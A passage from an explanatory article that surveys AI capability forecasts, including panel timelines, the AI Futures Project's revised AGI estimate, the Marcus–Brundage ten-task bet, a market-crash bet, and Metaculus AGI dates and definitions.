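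The panel also forecast when an AI would succeed at 80 percent of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. If an AI did this in 2027, all three medians would have been too late. If none had done it by 2031, the experts' median would have been too early, but progress could still have continued.

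#### The AI Futures Project

In early 2025 researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that they checked their predictions in February 2026 and concluded that progress had run at about two-thirds of the pace they expected. It also reports that they moved their AGI forecast to between 2029 and 2032.

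If research moves at two-thirds of the expected pace, work that was expected to take three years takes four and a half. Finishing that late is evidence against the original schedule, but it is much stronger evidence against a stall, in which the pace would be close to zero.

The group has since defined a more specific milestone, the Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group originally used METR's time horizons to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive. The update also considered AI companies' revenue and the uplift from AI (how much it speeds up people's work), and the group's forecasts became slightly earlier.

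OpenAI's survey, in which the median respondent would give up 40 percent of the team to keep the agents, is a rough way to track this milestone. If software engineers answered 100 percent, that would suggest the Automated Coder had arrived, though a hypothetical choice is weaker evidence than a real one. Even then, the company might need people to decide what to build and which research ideas to pursue.

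#### Marcus against Brundage

Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on a bet on December 30, 2024. Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. He bet that AI would be able to do at least 8 of these 10 tasks by the end of 2027:

1. Understand a new film and answer questions about its plot and characters
2. Do the same for a new novel
3. Write biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
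4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert
7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books
8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays
9. Make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries
10. Convert mathematical proofs into a form that software can check

If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Brundage therefore needs about a 91 percent chance of winning to break even. Judges both men accept will decide whether each task is feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of compute and ten weeks of one person's work. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count.

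The bet has more than a year to run. *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, a page on the public forecasting site Metaculus, gave Marcus an 83 percent chance in January 2025. That figure was based on only 54 forecasters and is too old to show who is ahead now. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the fourth task and recent Lean proofs to the tenth, but the judges may want a wider range of games and papers.

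Brundage's threshold of eight tasks is harder to meet than it looks, because only seven of the tasks don't demand work worthy of a major prize. Both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence. But Marcus would win whether AI managed two tasks or seven, so we will learn much more about the state of research from the number of successes than from who wins.

#### A bet on the market

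In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (a different Marcus) staked $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026. They count it as a crash if at least two of these happen: OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's is below $400 million, and Nvidia's data center revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

Nvidia reported $89 billion of data center revenue for the quarter that ended in July 2026, so that revenue would have to fall by more than 90 percent to meet the bet's condition for Nvidia. But the absence of a crash is weak evidence that research is progressing, because revenue could stay far above the bet's thresholds long after research stalls. The two bettors disagree about the market, but both think AI will develop more gradually than people who expect AGI in 2027 do.

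#### Dates for AGI

Metaculus also asks when the first general AI system will arrive. In December 2024 its forecasters gave a 25 percent chance by 2027 and 50 percent by 2031, according to a review of forecasts by Benjamin Todd. Benchmark scores then rose quickly, but by February 2026 both dates had slipped by two years, to 2029 and 2033, as *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* reports.

Fourteen months had passed, so the expected wait grew by only about ten months, and that increase alone isn't evidence of a stall. In July 2026 the median was October 2032, slightly earlier than the February median.

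Forecasts also depend on how the question defines general AI. Metaculus's median forecast for a "weakly general" AI was August 2028, about four years earlier than for the full version, which also requires a robot to assemble a complicated model car. Slow progress in robotics could therefore delay the later date even if AI could already do all intellectual work.

The Forecasting Research Institute's question leaves out physical work. It resolves yes when more than half of the institute's panel agrees that a commercially available AI can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI must do so on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Meeting this standard would settle more than most benchmark records could, but a no might reflect only the price, since an AI that did the same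 work at ten times the cost wouldn't count.
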